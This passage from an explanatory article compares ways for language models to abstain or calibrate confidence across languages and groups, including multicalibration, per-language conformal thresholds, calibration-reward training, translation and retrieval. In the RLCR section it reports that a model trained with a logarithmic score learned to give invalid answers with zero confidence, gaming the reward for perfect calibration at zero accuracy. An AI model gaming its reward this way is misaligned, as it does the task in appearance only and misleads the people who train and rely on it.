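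Larger models may respond better to a stated confidence threshold. Moon reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* paper declined more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that declined every question.

The published averages allow a rough comparison between answers that would have been right and answers that would have been wrong. The figures below assume that a model gives the same answer whether or not it has the option to decline. For Moon's models, the threshold is 50%.

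| Model and method | Declined overall | Declined when it would have been right | Declined when it would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with an option to decline | 57% | 53% | 63% |
| Moon's models, with the "I abstain" line | 93% | 87% | 98% |
| Moon's models, with a threshold outside the model | 54% | 32% | 74% |

GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, but it was only 10 percentage points more likely to decline when it would have been wrong than when it would have been right. Declining raised the accuracy of its answers from 63.7% to 69.1%, but users lost about half of the right ones. The model may have declined some questions because the prompt warned that some might have no right option, although all of them did. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so using a cutoff on them to decide which questions to decline would almost certainly have worked better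 than the model's own choices.

The "I abstain" line prevented nearly all the errors in Moon's models because it made them decline nearly every question. Most of the few answers they still gave were right, but they answered only about one in eight of the questions they could have answered correctly.

The method in the last row made the models answer every question, then asked them separately whether each answer was true. It used questions with known answers to convert each reply into a probability, and withheld answers whose probability fell below the threshold. It declined about as often as GPT-4o but was far more selective, with a difference of 42 points between the last two columns.

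That result depended on having suitable questions with known answers. When Moon converted the probabilities using only TriviaQA and applied them to the more obscure questions in PopQA, the system let through too many errors. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than it would have by declining every question. When Moon did the reverse, converting with PopQA and testing on TriviaQA, the system was too cautious. So if a developer sets up such a system using questions about well-known subjects, people who ask about obscure ones could get more errors than the threshold implies.

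## Can confidence scores be corrected group by group?

The obvious way to fix errors like those of Moon's system is to make a separate correction for each kind of question. Unlike group DRO, this changes only the confidence scores or the threshold, not the model. It has worked in several tests, but it needs questions with known answers from every group, and regions with little data have the fewest of these.

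### One temperature for everybody

The best-known correction is temperature scaling. A model gives each possible answer a raw score z and then turns the scores into probabilities. The developer divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before that last step:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it, but the chosen answer stays the same. The developer picks the temperature that gives the right answers in a labelled sample the highest overall probability.

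In the invented example from the first section, a model had 80% confidence in all 1,000 of its answers, but got 85% of the 900 common questions right and 35% of the 100 rare ones. Suppose each question has four options and the model splits the remaining 20% evenly among the other three. A temperature of about 0.88 would raise its confidence on the common questions to 85%, and a temperature of about 5.2 would lower its confidence on the rare ones to 35%. The best single temperature for all 1,000 questions is 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, because the model's 80% confidence already matches its overall accuracy.

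A more flexible method called isotonic regression can adjust scores using any function that never decreases as confidence rises. It doesn't help here either, because both groups start at 80% and a single function has to give them the same new score.

Zhou and colleagues fitted a single temperature across 15 languages. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Aya, which was overconfident in every language, from 24.4 points to 15.4. The ECE of Llama 3.1, which was underconfident mainly outside English, rose slightly, from 22.4 points to 23.4.

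### Multicalibration step by step

Multicalibration corrects each group separately, even when the groups overlap. Detommaso and colleagues define the bias of a confidence score f at level p in group g as

$$\Delta_{p,g} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y - f(X) \mid f(X)=p,\; g(X)=1\,]$$

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and g(X) is 1 if the question belongs to the group. The score is multicalibrated to within a tolerance α if, for every group,

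$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\Delta_{P,g}^2 \mid g(X)=1\,] < \frac{\alpha}{\Pr(g(X)=1)}$$

The left side is the squared bias, averaged over the confidence levels that occur in the group.

To correct the scores group by group, an algorithm calculates a product for each combination of group and confidence level: the combination's squared bias times its share of all questions. It picks the combination with the largest product, shifts the scores in it by the bias, and repeats. It stops when each group's products add up to less than α.

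Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 questions are about housing, 180 of them common and 20 rare. The model gets 153 of the common housing questions right (85%) but only one of the rare ones (5%). With groups for common, rare and housing questions, and a tolerance of 0.001, the algorithm makes three corrections:

| Step | Group and current confidence | Accuracy | Share × squared bias | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
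| 1 | Rare, 80% | 35% | 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.02025 | 35% |
| 2 | Common, 80% | 85% | 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.00225 | 85% |
| 3 | Housing, 35% | 5% | 0.02 × 0.30² = 0.0018 | 5% |
| Stop | Rare, 35% | 42.5% | 0.08 × 0.075² = 0.00045 | No change |

At the start, confidence on the housing questions looked well calibrated, since 77% of the answers were right and the stated confidence was 80%. The problem appeared only after the first two corrections separated rare questions from common ones. The third correction then left the confidence for the other 80 rare questions slightly too low, which is why the algorithm has to recheck groups it has already corrected. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the product in the fourth column, and together they lower it from 0.16 to about 0.136.

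The definition allows more bias in smaller groups, because it divides α by the group's share of the questions. With α at 0.001, a group that makes up a tenth of the questions can have a typical bias of up to 10 points. If one question in a thousand is about Wyoming, the limit on the squared bias for that group is 1, the largest value it can take, so the score can pass this test with almost any confidence on Wyoming. A smaller α would tighten these limits, but the developer would need much more data to measure such small products of group share and squared bias.

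### Where the groups come from

Correcting a chatbot's confidence scores group by group requires someone to define the groups, because the chatbot gets only a prompt. A bank that wants to calibrate credit scores by age already has its customers' ages. Detommaso and colleagues tried two ways of forming groups. One converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups prompts whose numbers are similar. The other asks a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involves mathematics or needs at least high-school knowledge.

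The study tested four small open models on six sets of questions. Before any correction, the average squared calibration error on law questions was 0.126, a typical gap of about 36 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Its best multicalibration method reduced the error to 0.0085, a typical gap of about 9 points.

Most of that improvement didn't require correcting each group separately. A single correction with two adjustable numbers, applied to every question alike, reduced the error on law to 0.0096. The group-based method did better in all 16 subjects, usually by a small amount. These models started out badly miscalibrated in nearly every subject, so one correction could fix a lot.

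The standard algorithm also overfitted, meaning it learned chance patterns in small groups. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, it did worse than a simple correction that ignored groups. Detommaso and colleagues improved it by correcting larger ranges of confidence at once and by stopping when errors on separate test questions no longer fell. Their version also stops if the next combination to correct contains too few questions. This is statistically sensible, but the smallest groups may never get a correction.

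A group can also be too broad. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, looked at computer security questions on which a score already corrected by topic gave 70 to 80% confidence. Average confidence closely matched accuracy, at 76% and 75%, but accuracy varied widely within the group. The model, Qwen3-8B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. When the reasoning included several plausible answers, only 50% of its final answers were right, compared with 91% of the rest.

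They therefore added groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) on questions not used to fit the corrections.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| The same for all questions | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
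| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15.0%. The gain was smallest on PopQA, which has the most obscure subjects and was the only dataset where topic was more useful than reasoning. Perhaps a model's reasoning doesn't always contain expressions of doubt when the model never learned the fact, though PopQA differs from the other datasets in more than the rarity of its subjects.

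Corrections based only on the model's reasoning also improved calibration within topics, although the algorithm was not given the topics. Such corrections might also help with subjects nobody has thought to list, provided that doubt appears in the model's reasoning about them in the same way as it does for subjects in the labelled sample.

### One threshold for calibrated groups

If confidence scores are calibrated within every group, the groups can share one threshold. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ, the break-even confidence is λ/(1+λ), as before, and calibration makes it the same in every group. A single threshold at that point gives each named group the best average score that any confidence-based rule could, even one with a separate threshold for each group.

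With a penalty of 3 points, correcting the scores in the invented example raises the total from 200 points to 360, because the system then declines the rare questions. The best threshold for a group can therefore leave that group with no answers. The calculation also assumes that errors and refusals harm everyone equally. If people with rare questions have nowhere else to ask, a refusal harms them more, and the best threshold for them is lower.

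### Confidence from a different layer for each language

An alternative to correcting the final score is to take the score from an earlier stage of the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and its probabilities normally come from the last one. Zhou and colleagues also measured the probability that each earlier layer assigned to the model's final answer. For English, calibration kept improving up to the last layer. For most other languages, it was best a few layers earlier and then got worse. The researchers suggest that training mainly on English has tuned the last layers to English.

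LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble) uses a labelled sample in each language to find the layers that are better calibrated than the model's final layer. It then averages the confidence from those layers. A developer can also apply temperature scaling or isotonic regression fitted to that language alone.

| Source of confidence | Llama 3.1 ECE | Llama 3.1 AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
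| Last layer | 22.4 points | 0.64 | 24.4 points | 0.68 |
| Same set of layers for all languages | 11.8 | 0.74 | 13.1 | 0.69 |
| LACE | 6.0 | 0.73 | 11.4 | 0.68 |
| LACE with isotonic regression | 3.1 | 0.69 | 3.5 | 0.67 |

For Llama, using the earlier layers also improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, which adjusting a temperature can do little to improve. The ranking barely changed for Aya. Choosing layers separately for each language further improved calibration but not ranking. The main comparison doesn't include an isotonic regression fitted to each language's last-layer scores, so it's unclear how much of the final improvement needed the earlier layers.

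LACE helped less when Llama had to write out its answers. On maths problems, ECE outside English fell from 38.4 points to 19.3, but in English it worsened from 14.8 to 18.1. LACE also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell models through an interface don't usually provide.

Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 labelled questions per language. With 500, the method chose mostly the same layers, with an average overlap of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell to 0.65 with 200 questions and 0.51 with 100. Overlap measures how stable the choice of layers was, not how much calibration suffered.

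### Answer sets and the Somali threshold

Conformal prediction builds a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, instead of correcting the confidence in one answer. The share of sets that contain the right answer is called set coverage, which is different from coverage in selective prediction.

The usual version starts with n labelled cases and gives each a score s, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. For a target miss rate ε, the developer finds the k-th smallest score:

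$$\hat{q} = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

The set for a new case contains every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q̂. With 99 labelled cases and a 90% target, k is 90. If the new case is like the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds whether the model is good or bad, but a bad model produces larger sets.

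In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) used this method to sort news articles in 16 languages into seven topics. If the set contained only one topic, the system assigned it automatically. Otherwise, it passed the article to a person. An automatic label is wrong only when the set misses the right topic, so with a 90% target, at most 10% of all articles should be automatically given a wrong label.

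With one threshold for all languages, set coverage was 90.2% on average but only 77.5% for Somali. Languages with more labelled articles and more confident predictions had largely determined the threshold. With a separate threshold for each language, coverage was between 89.1% and 91.0% for every language. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Threshold for Somali articles | Passed to a person | Automatic labels that were right | Wrong automatic labels per 100 articles | Right automatic labels per 100 articles |
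|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all languages | 9.5% | 79.5% | 19 | 72 |
| Somali only | 42.9% | 94.4% | 3 | 54 |

The correction prevented about 15 wrong labels per 100 articles, but it also held back 18 correct ones until a person could check them. A newsroom with Somali-speaking editors would probably accept that, but in a newsroom without them, the held articles would stay unsorted.

Vangala and Navya's model was a simple classifier based on counts of words and letter sequences, which trains in minutes on one processor core. They also used a similar classifier to judge the sentiment of tweets, including some in Oromo and Tigrinya, two languages missing from its training data. With the shared threshold, it labelled 9% of the Oromo tweets and 17% of the Tigrinya ones automatically, but only about a third of those labels were right, no better than guessing among three options. When each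 language had its own threshold, the classifier passed at least 95% of the tweets in each to a person. Its poor accuracy on these languages is a limit that no threshold can remove, like the p/c ceiling for rare diseases.

The Somali repair was cheap in labels. Vangala and Navya recommend 100 to 200 per language. The average set coverage is right even with 20, but a developer sets the threshold only once and may be unlucky with the sample. The standard deviation is roughly

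$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{n}}$$

which is 6.7 points for 20 labels, 3 points for 100 and 2.1 points for 200, close to what they measured. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) makes the same point about fairness methods in general: splitting the labelled data by group leaves each group with a smaller sample and a less certain result.

The labeled examples must also resemble the cases the system will handle. When Vangala and Navya set the thresholds on one official part of the tweet collection and tested them on another, set coverage for Moroccan Arabic fell to 79.8%, even though the dialect had its own threshold.

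### Equal set coverage or equal set size

Even with equal set coverage, prediction sets can be much less useful to some groups than to others. Suppose a topic classifier's first choice is right for 90% of English articles. For Somali articles, its first choice is right 70% of the time, its second 13% and its third 7%. To reach 90% coverage, each set needs one topic in English but three in Somali. If the developer limits sets to one topic in both languages, Somali coverage drops to 70%. Only a classifier that is more accurate on Somali articles could equalise both coverage and set size at these levels.

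Gao and others derive this conflict more generally in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* (2026). Yao and colleagues also found it when they applied Vangala and Navya's method to gpt-6-luna's answers in 51 languages. A shared threshold missed the 90% target in 16 languages, and separate thresholds met it in all 16. But the share of Swahili requests with a single-answer set fell from 27% to 7%, while the English share rose from 53% to 56%. The gap between English and the language with the lowest share grew from 30 percentage points to 51.

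Part of that increase is an artefact of gpt-6-luna rounding its probabilities to two decimals. With another way of scoring the answers, the lead grew only from 30 to 35 points.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) tested how well people make decisions with the help of prediction sets. Their performance was much more closely related to set size and the share of single-answer sets than to coverage. The paper therefore recommends equalising either set size or the share of single-answer sets across groups, rather than coverage.

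That advice suits a person who can reject a bad suggestion. It suits an automatic system much less, because sets for a difficult group can be kept short only by leaving out the right answer more often. If nobody checks the Somali labels, handling more articles doesn't make a threshold fairer when it also keeps 19 wrong labels per 100 articles.

### What a guarantee costs in labels

Even if a system's prediction sets contain the correct answer 90% of the time, more than 10% of the answers it gives by itself can be wrong. To limit that error rate, a developer has to test the confidence threshold on questions with known answers.

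Suppose the developer wants to be 90% confident that at most 5% of the answers given are wrong. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers would be 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 10% at n = 45:

$$0.95^{44} = 0.105, \qquad 0.95^{45} = 0.099$$

The developer therefore needs at least 45 answers with no errors. The minimum rises to 77 with one error and to 105 with two.

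That minimum applies when the developer tests one threshold chosen in advance. If the developer tests 50 thresholds and keeps the best, one of them may pass by luck. A standard correction divides the allowed 10% chance of a mistake by 50, which leaves 0.2% for each test. Since 0.95¹²² is about 0.19%, the minimum rises to 122 answers without an error.

Yao and colleagues used a procedure that tests the strictest threshold first and works down until one fails. This avoids the division by 50, but the strictest threshold has to pass first, and few answers score above it. In their smaller sample, with 83 labelled requests per language, no language had more than 26 answers above a threshold of 0.99, so they could not certify any threshold in any language.

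These minimums are for answered questions, so reaching them takes more labelled requests. At a threshold of 0.9, gpt-6-luna answered 27% of Javanese requests, so getting 45 answers would take about 167 labelled requests. A good threshold can also fail by bad luck. If its true error rate is 2%, there is a 40% chance that 45 answers will contain no errors.

Yao and colleagues could certify a threshold more often when they had more labels. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded across 51 languages and 200 random samples.

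| Labelled requests per language | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 30% | 27% |
| 300 | 11% | 63% | 55% |
| 500 | 18% | 87% | 78% |

Average results are better for English than for the languages where a guarantee is most needed. With 500 labels, Perplexity's model had a passing threshold every time in English but only 12% of the time in Khmer. When no threshold passes, the system has to send every request to a person.

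A developer could skip the certification and choose the lowest threshold that keeps errors within 5% in the labelled sample. With thresholds chosen this way, the error rate on new requests exceeded 5% about half of the time, as one would expect when the threshold is chosen to put the error rate right at the limit.

Even these uncertified thresholds did not remove English's advantage. With 500 labels per language and the same 5% target, English coverage was 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points higher than the average of the other languages, depending on the model. For gpt-6-luna, coverage was 58% in English and 10% in Javanese. A separate threshold lets a developer choose how many answers to withhold in each language to reduce errors. It can't give Javanese the same coverage as English at the same error rate, because that depends on how accurate the model is in each language and how well its confidence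 scores rank correct answers above wrong ones.

### Groups too small to label

A large company could feasibly label 500 requests in each of 51 languages. Local law involves many more groups, since 50 US states and ten areas of law make 500. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% in each group would take at least 22,500 checked answers in total, all correct, and several times as many questions if the model declines most of them. For ultra-rare diseases, a similar guarantee needed 26,600 patients.

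Merging groups reduces the number of labelled questions needed. Salem and colleagues nest narrow groups inside broader ones and drop any group with fewer than 30 labelled questions. The model can then answer a question from a dropped group only if its confidence score passes the threshold for a broader group. This is reasonable if the small group resembles the others it is merged with. But if Wyoming shares a threshold with nine other states and the model is worse on Wyoming, the average can again hide those errors.

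Wyoming's rules on deposits fit into a few paragraphs of statute, which may not be enough material for 45 separate questions. A lawyer could word that many, but many would test the same deadline, and a model that has the deadline wrong would fail all of those together. The calculation assumes independent answers, so these questions wouldn't support the guarantee. Checking them all would also give the developer a correct list of Wyoming's deposit rules, which would be more useful to the tenant than a better confidence score.

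## Do better training, translation or retrieval help more than rescoring?

Rescoring can stop a system from giving a wrong answer but can't supply the right one, so it improves accuracy only by making the system answer fewer questions. Du and colleagues measured this tradeoff for Tamil. With a threshold chosen in English, the system answered 80% of Tamil questions and got 90% of those answers right. Raising the threshold until 95% of the answers were right cut the share of questions answered to 60%. Per 100 Tamil questions, users would get 3 wrong answers instead of 8, but only 57 right answers instead of 72.

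Besides rescoring, a developer can have the model check its own work, train it to report its confidence more accurately, translate the question, or let the model look things up. These approaches change the answer or the method for deciding whether to give it.

### Reviewing an answer in related languages

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024), Feng, Shi and colleagues had a model use other languages to check its own answers. The model first answers a multiple-choice question in, say, Nepali. It then writes a paragraph in each of three related languages about whether that answer is correct. Finally, it reads the three paragraphs and abstains if it judges the answer false. This takes five calls to the model instead of one.

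The researchers tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Aya-13B, which have all since been superseded. Their low-resource languages were Bengali, Tamil, Nepali, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu and Kannada. They measured abstain accuracy, the share of questions on which the model either kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one.

On exam questions in these seven languages, GPT-4 scored 67.8% with reviews in related languages, 63.1% with reviews in randomly chosen languages and 61.7% with reviews in English. The best older method scored about 62%. In the paper's other main comparisons, the lead over the best older method was only about 2 to 3 points. GPT-4 scored much higher in high-resource languages, at 78.5%.

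Abstain accuracy can be misleading because it depends on how often the model is right. Deciding by coin toss whether to answer scores 50%, but a model that gets 35% of questions right can score 65% by declining all of them. A gain in a language where the model is weak could therefore come from declining more often rather than from getting better at recognizing wrong answers.

Reviews can also be wrong, and *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) tries to determine when a model should ignore them. The model judges its answer three times without a review and three times with one. The method measures how far the judgments without reviews are from an even split and how far the reviews shift them. It uses the majority judgment with reviews if the shift is larger, and the majority without them otherwise. A multilingual version pools the judgments made with reviews in several languages.

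The table gives average abstain accuracy for Bengali, Telugu, Nepali and Kannada.

| Questions and model | Asking for a percentage | Reviews in related languages | CausalAbstain, multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams, Aya-13B | 50.7% | 56.1% | 56.1% |
| Exams, ChatGPT | 59.6% | 47.1% | 55.5% |
| Exams, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 66.0% | 68.7% |
| Common sense, Aya-13B | 50.3% | 55.6% | 63.2% |
| Common sense, ChatGPT | 60.3% | 50.3% | 53.4% |
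| Common sense, GPT-4o | 43.9% | 69.2% | 71.6% |

CausalAbstain matched or beat the earlier method every time. But with ChatGPT, asking for a confidence percentage worked better than either method, so a developer would have to test each model.

The rule for ignoring reviews probably adds little. In the single-language version, it can't change the decision. If the reviews reverse the majority, they must have shifted the judgments past an even split, so the shift is always the larger difference and the rule keeps the reviews. If they don't reverse it, the majority is the same with or without them. The multilingual version scored only 0.6 to 2.3 points higher than a plain vote among the judgments made with reviews, so most of its advantage may come from counting more votes.

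### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model works out an answer, considers what could be wrong with it, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

$$R = Y - (q - Y)^2$$

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards being right, and the second subtracts the squared error in the stated confidence.

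Suppose the model has a 35% chance of being right, as on the rare questions in the invented example. If it states 80%, it earns 0.96 when right and loses 0.64 when wrong, an average of −0.08. Stating 35% earns 0.12 on average. In general, the best confidence to state is the true chance p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Unlike the grading penalties described earlier, this reward doesn't depend on a chosen threshold.

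Some other ways of scoring confidence can backfire. The researchers tried a logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit, in a guessing game where the model was usually unsure. The model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was zero. This didn't happen with the same score on ordinary factual questions.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with accompanying paragraphs of text, then tested it on other subjects too. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers. ECE is in percentage points.

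| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, ordinary | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 37 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 62.2% | 60.8% | 38 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.4% | 12.1% | 88 | 34 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 39.5% | 41.5% | 60 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% | 91.3% | 9 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

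Of these tests, RLCR reduced ECE most on obscure facts, but ECE there remained much higher than on general trivia. The model's confidence on SimpleQA probably averaged about 46%, although only 12% of its answers were right. On common-sense questions, which it nearly always got right, it became badly underconfident.

A separate scoring model, trained on the ordinary version's answers, had an ECE of only 6 points on SimpleQA but was underconfident by about 42 points on common-sense questions. Its scores may have looked accurate on obscure facts mainly because they tended to be low.

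*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with supervised training on confidence, which by itself lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61 on kinds of question the training had not covered. Adding reinforcement learning that rewards good confidence gave the best overall results. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps RLCR's squared-error reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

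The RLCR tests were all in English, so they don't show whether the gains reach other languages. *Shared Doubt* (2026) offers indirect evidence. It trained a small classifier to estimate confidence from a model's internal activity, then tested it on languages the classifier wasn't trained on. The classifier transferred best between related languages with the same script and worst to the most distant language. Its calibration held up when the model was about equally accurate in the training and test languages, but models are often less accurate in low-resource languages than in English.

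Training can also improve the answers themselves. In 81 experiments with decision models, Du and colleagues found that skills learned from English examples carried over to Tamil. A few thousand examples in the target language narrowed the largest accuracy gaps, though the gains diminished after about 2,000. Neither more examples nor retraining every parameter closed those gaps, and accuracy was harder to repair than calibration.

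### Translating the question into English

If a model works best in English, a developer can translate each question into English first. Yao and colleagues did this with 50,000 voice-assistant requests in 50 languages, using gpt-5.4-mini as the translator and keeping the threshold at 0.9. Among requests that a model got right in both languages, English's lead in automatic handling fell from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points.

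| Before → after translation | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy outside English | 74% → 76% | 80% → 85% | 82% → 85% |
| Coverage, Swahili | 36% → 58% | 41% → 72% | 48% → 76% |
| Coverage, Javanese | 27% → 57% | 47% → 73% | 55% → 76% |
| Selective error, Swahili | 5.8% → 7.1% | 5.2% → 4.8% | 4.0% → 6.1% |
| English's lead in coverage at a 5% error target | 17.3 → 13.7 points | 18.0 → 6.7 points | 18.9 → 10.8 points |

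With OpenAI's model, Swahili speakers would get about 54 right answers per 100 requests instead of 34, and 4 wrong ones instead of 2. For requests to play music, most people would probably accept the extra wrong answers to get the extra right ones.

The last row shows that translation didn't make the languages equal. A translated request is English text, so the model is about as confident in its answer as it would be for an original English request. But if the translation has lost part of the meaning, the answer is more likely to be wrong. Some languages then need stricter thresholds to keep the same error rate as the others, which lowers their coverage again.

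These requests were originally written in English, so translating them back might have just recovered the original wording. About 18% of the translations matched it exactly, but the improvement remained when these were excluded. Translation also helped with requests that native speakers had written in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. Coverage rose by 18 to 38 points and accuracy by 5 to 22, depending on the model.

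### When a rough translation isn't enough

Sorting voice-assistant requests is an easy case for translation. The model only has to recognise the type of request, such as asking for the time, and even a clumsy translation usually preserves that. A tenant's question may depend on a finer detail, such as whether 15 days run from the end of the tenancy or from the landlord's receipt of an address. If the translation loses this distinction, the English question can read clearly but have a different answer.

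Fadli and colleagues had mixed results when they used a small model to translate sentences from Indonesian regional languages into Indonesian before Jev classified their sentiment or emotion. Accuracy fell in 6 of 13 language versions but rose by 11.7 points in Buginese, where Jev was weakest. Giving Jev the original Indonesian sentences instead raised accuracy on the Buginese set by 37.2 points, so a better translator could have helped much more.

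Translation may also make local knowledge harder for a model to use. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models on general and culture-specific questions, in English and in 13 other languages. They estimated how much worse each model did in the local language than in English. If the drop was smaller on questions about local culture than on general ones, the local language was probably giving the model better access to local knowledge.

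This was the case in 98% of the combinations of model and language compared. For Telugu and Nepali, the two languages with the fewest resources, the average results imply that a model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 31% chance in the local language if the question was general and 53% if it was cultural. For cultural questions in Chinese and French, the local language was better than English on average.

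### Answers built on looked-up documents

Unlike translation, retrieval can supply a fact that the model doesn't know in any language, because the system searches for relevant documents and the model writes its answer from them. The rare-disease retriever, for instance, relied on curated profiles instead of a language model's memory.

Legal publishers adopted retrieval early, and some advertised it as a cure for invented citations. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4.

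The 2026 tests on voting rules are a better guide to current systems. The systems tested could search the web, but they still gave many deficient answers and almost never declined to answer. The questions concerned a national election that many organisations were writing about, so the results may overstate how well these systems would answer questions about a state's tenancy law or a town's bylaws.

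Retrieving the right document may not help if the model handles its language poorly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) gave models the correct evidence for each claim they had to check. A Llama model got 80% right in English but only 18% in Romanian, a score so low that trouble with the answer format may have contributed. Translating the Romanian into English raised the score to 51%, and translating the Greek raised it from 25% to 64%. A Qwen model gained only 4 to 8 points from translation in the two languages.

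### Missing documents and the wrong state's law

When a search finds nothing useful, the model should become less confident. Damani and colleagues tested this by removing one or both of the key paragraphs from two-thirds of their HotpotQA questions. After ordinary training, the model's confidence was 54 points too high and didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. After RLCR, its calibration error (ECE) was 8 points, and its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.80. But the model had trained on questions with the same kind of gap, and the researchers didn't measure whether it declined to answer.

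A document from the wrong place is harder to detect. Suppose the Wyoming tenant's chatbot finds New York's deposit law. It can read the law correctly, answer "14 days" and link to a genuine statute. The answer would pass a check that the source exists and contains the stated number. Retrieval could make the error more convincing than a wrong guess from memory. An out-of-date page causes the same problem. Some of the voting chatbots relied on information about past elections instead of declining to answer.

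Taranukhin and Shwartz propose testing for this by changing the jurisdiction or date in a question while leaving the same source in view. If the new facts make the source inapplicable, the system should change its answer, ask for more information or decline to answer. A model that still gives the old deadline has found a relevant document without checking whether it applies. In their scoring scheme, a system gets no credit for its choice of response if it presents an unsupported deadline as settled law, even if it cites a real source.

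Software could catch some of these errors without any confidence score. If every statute in the collection is labeled with its state and effective date, a program can reject New York's law before the model reads it. The tenant still has to name the state, and somebody has to keep the labels current.

### Choosing a repair

The best repair depends on whether the model already has the right answer.

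| Repair | What it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Labelled questions from each group | The system withholds many right answers where the model is weak |
| Reviews in related languages | Several extra model calls per question | The reviews repeat the model's own mistakes |
| Rewards for accurate confidence | Access to training and many questions with known answers | The model remains overconfident about obscure facts |
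| Translation | A good translator for that language | The translation changes the meaning, or the model lacks the fact in English too |
| Retrieval | A current document that the search can find | The document is real but doesn't apply |

Translation suits the Javanese speaker whose request the model interpreted correctly but answered with too little confidence. It needs no labelled Javanese questions, and it recovered far more coverage than a separate threshold did. The model may not have the answer to the Wyoming tenant's question. Better confidence training could at most make it abstain, whereas retrieval could give it the statute.

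Some people need more than one of these fixes, and each can introduce errors. For example, a Tamil-speaking tenant's question in Wyoming might go through a translator, a search engine and a language model. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three work only 73% of the time. But the language model's confidence score may reflect only how well it interpreted the document it received, so the score could still be 90%.

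## What happens to the person when the system abstains?

Even after good repairs, a system will still decline some questions, and the person who asked must act without its answer. Studies that simulate the benefits of selective prediction often assume that people then act exactly as they would have without the AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this assumption on 259 hospital clinicians and found that it doesn't quite hold.

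### "The model defers to you"

The clinicians, most of them doctors, read case descriptions based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), and a patient can have any combination of them. The clinicians rated how likely each cause was and chose treatments.

An AI model had made 135 predictions, one about each of three causes for each of 45 patients. The researchers picked out 28 predictions on which the model's accuracy averaged 10%. Every clinician judged three patients without the AI and then six with it. A random draw decided whether they saw all of the model's predictions for those six or saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of those 28.

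The table covers only the judgments affected by those 28 predictions and uses figures from the paper's revised version.

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients not needing a treatment who got it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients needing a treatment who didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Diagnoses that were right | 63% | 53% | 62% |
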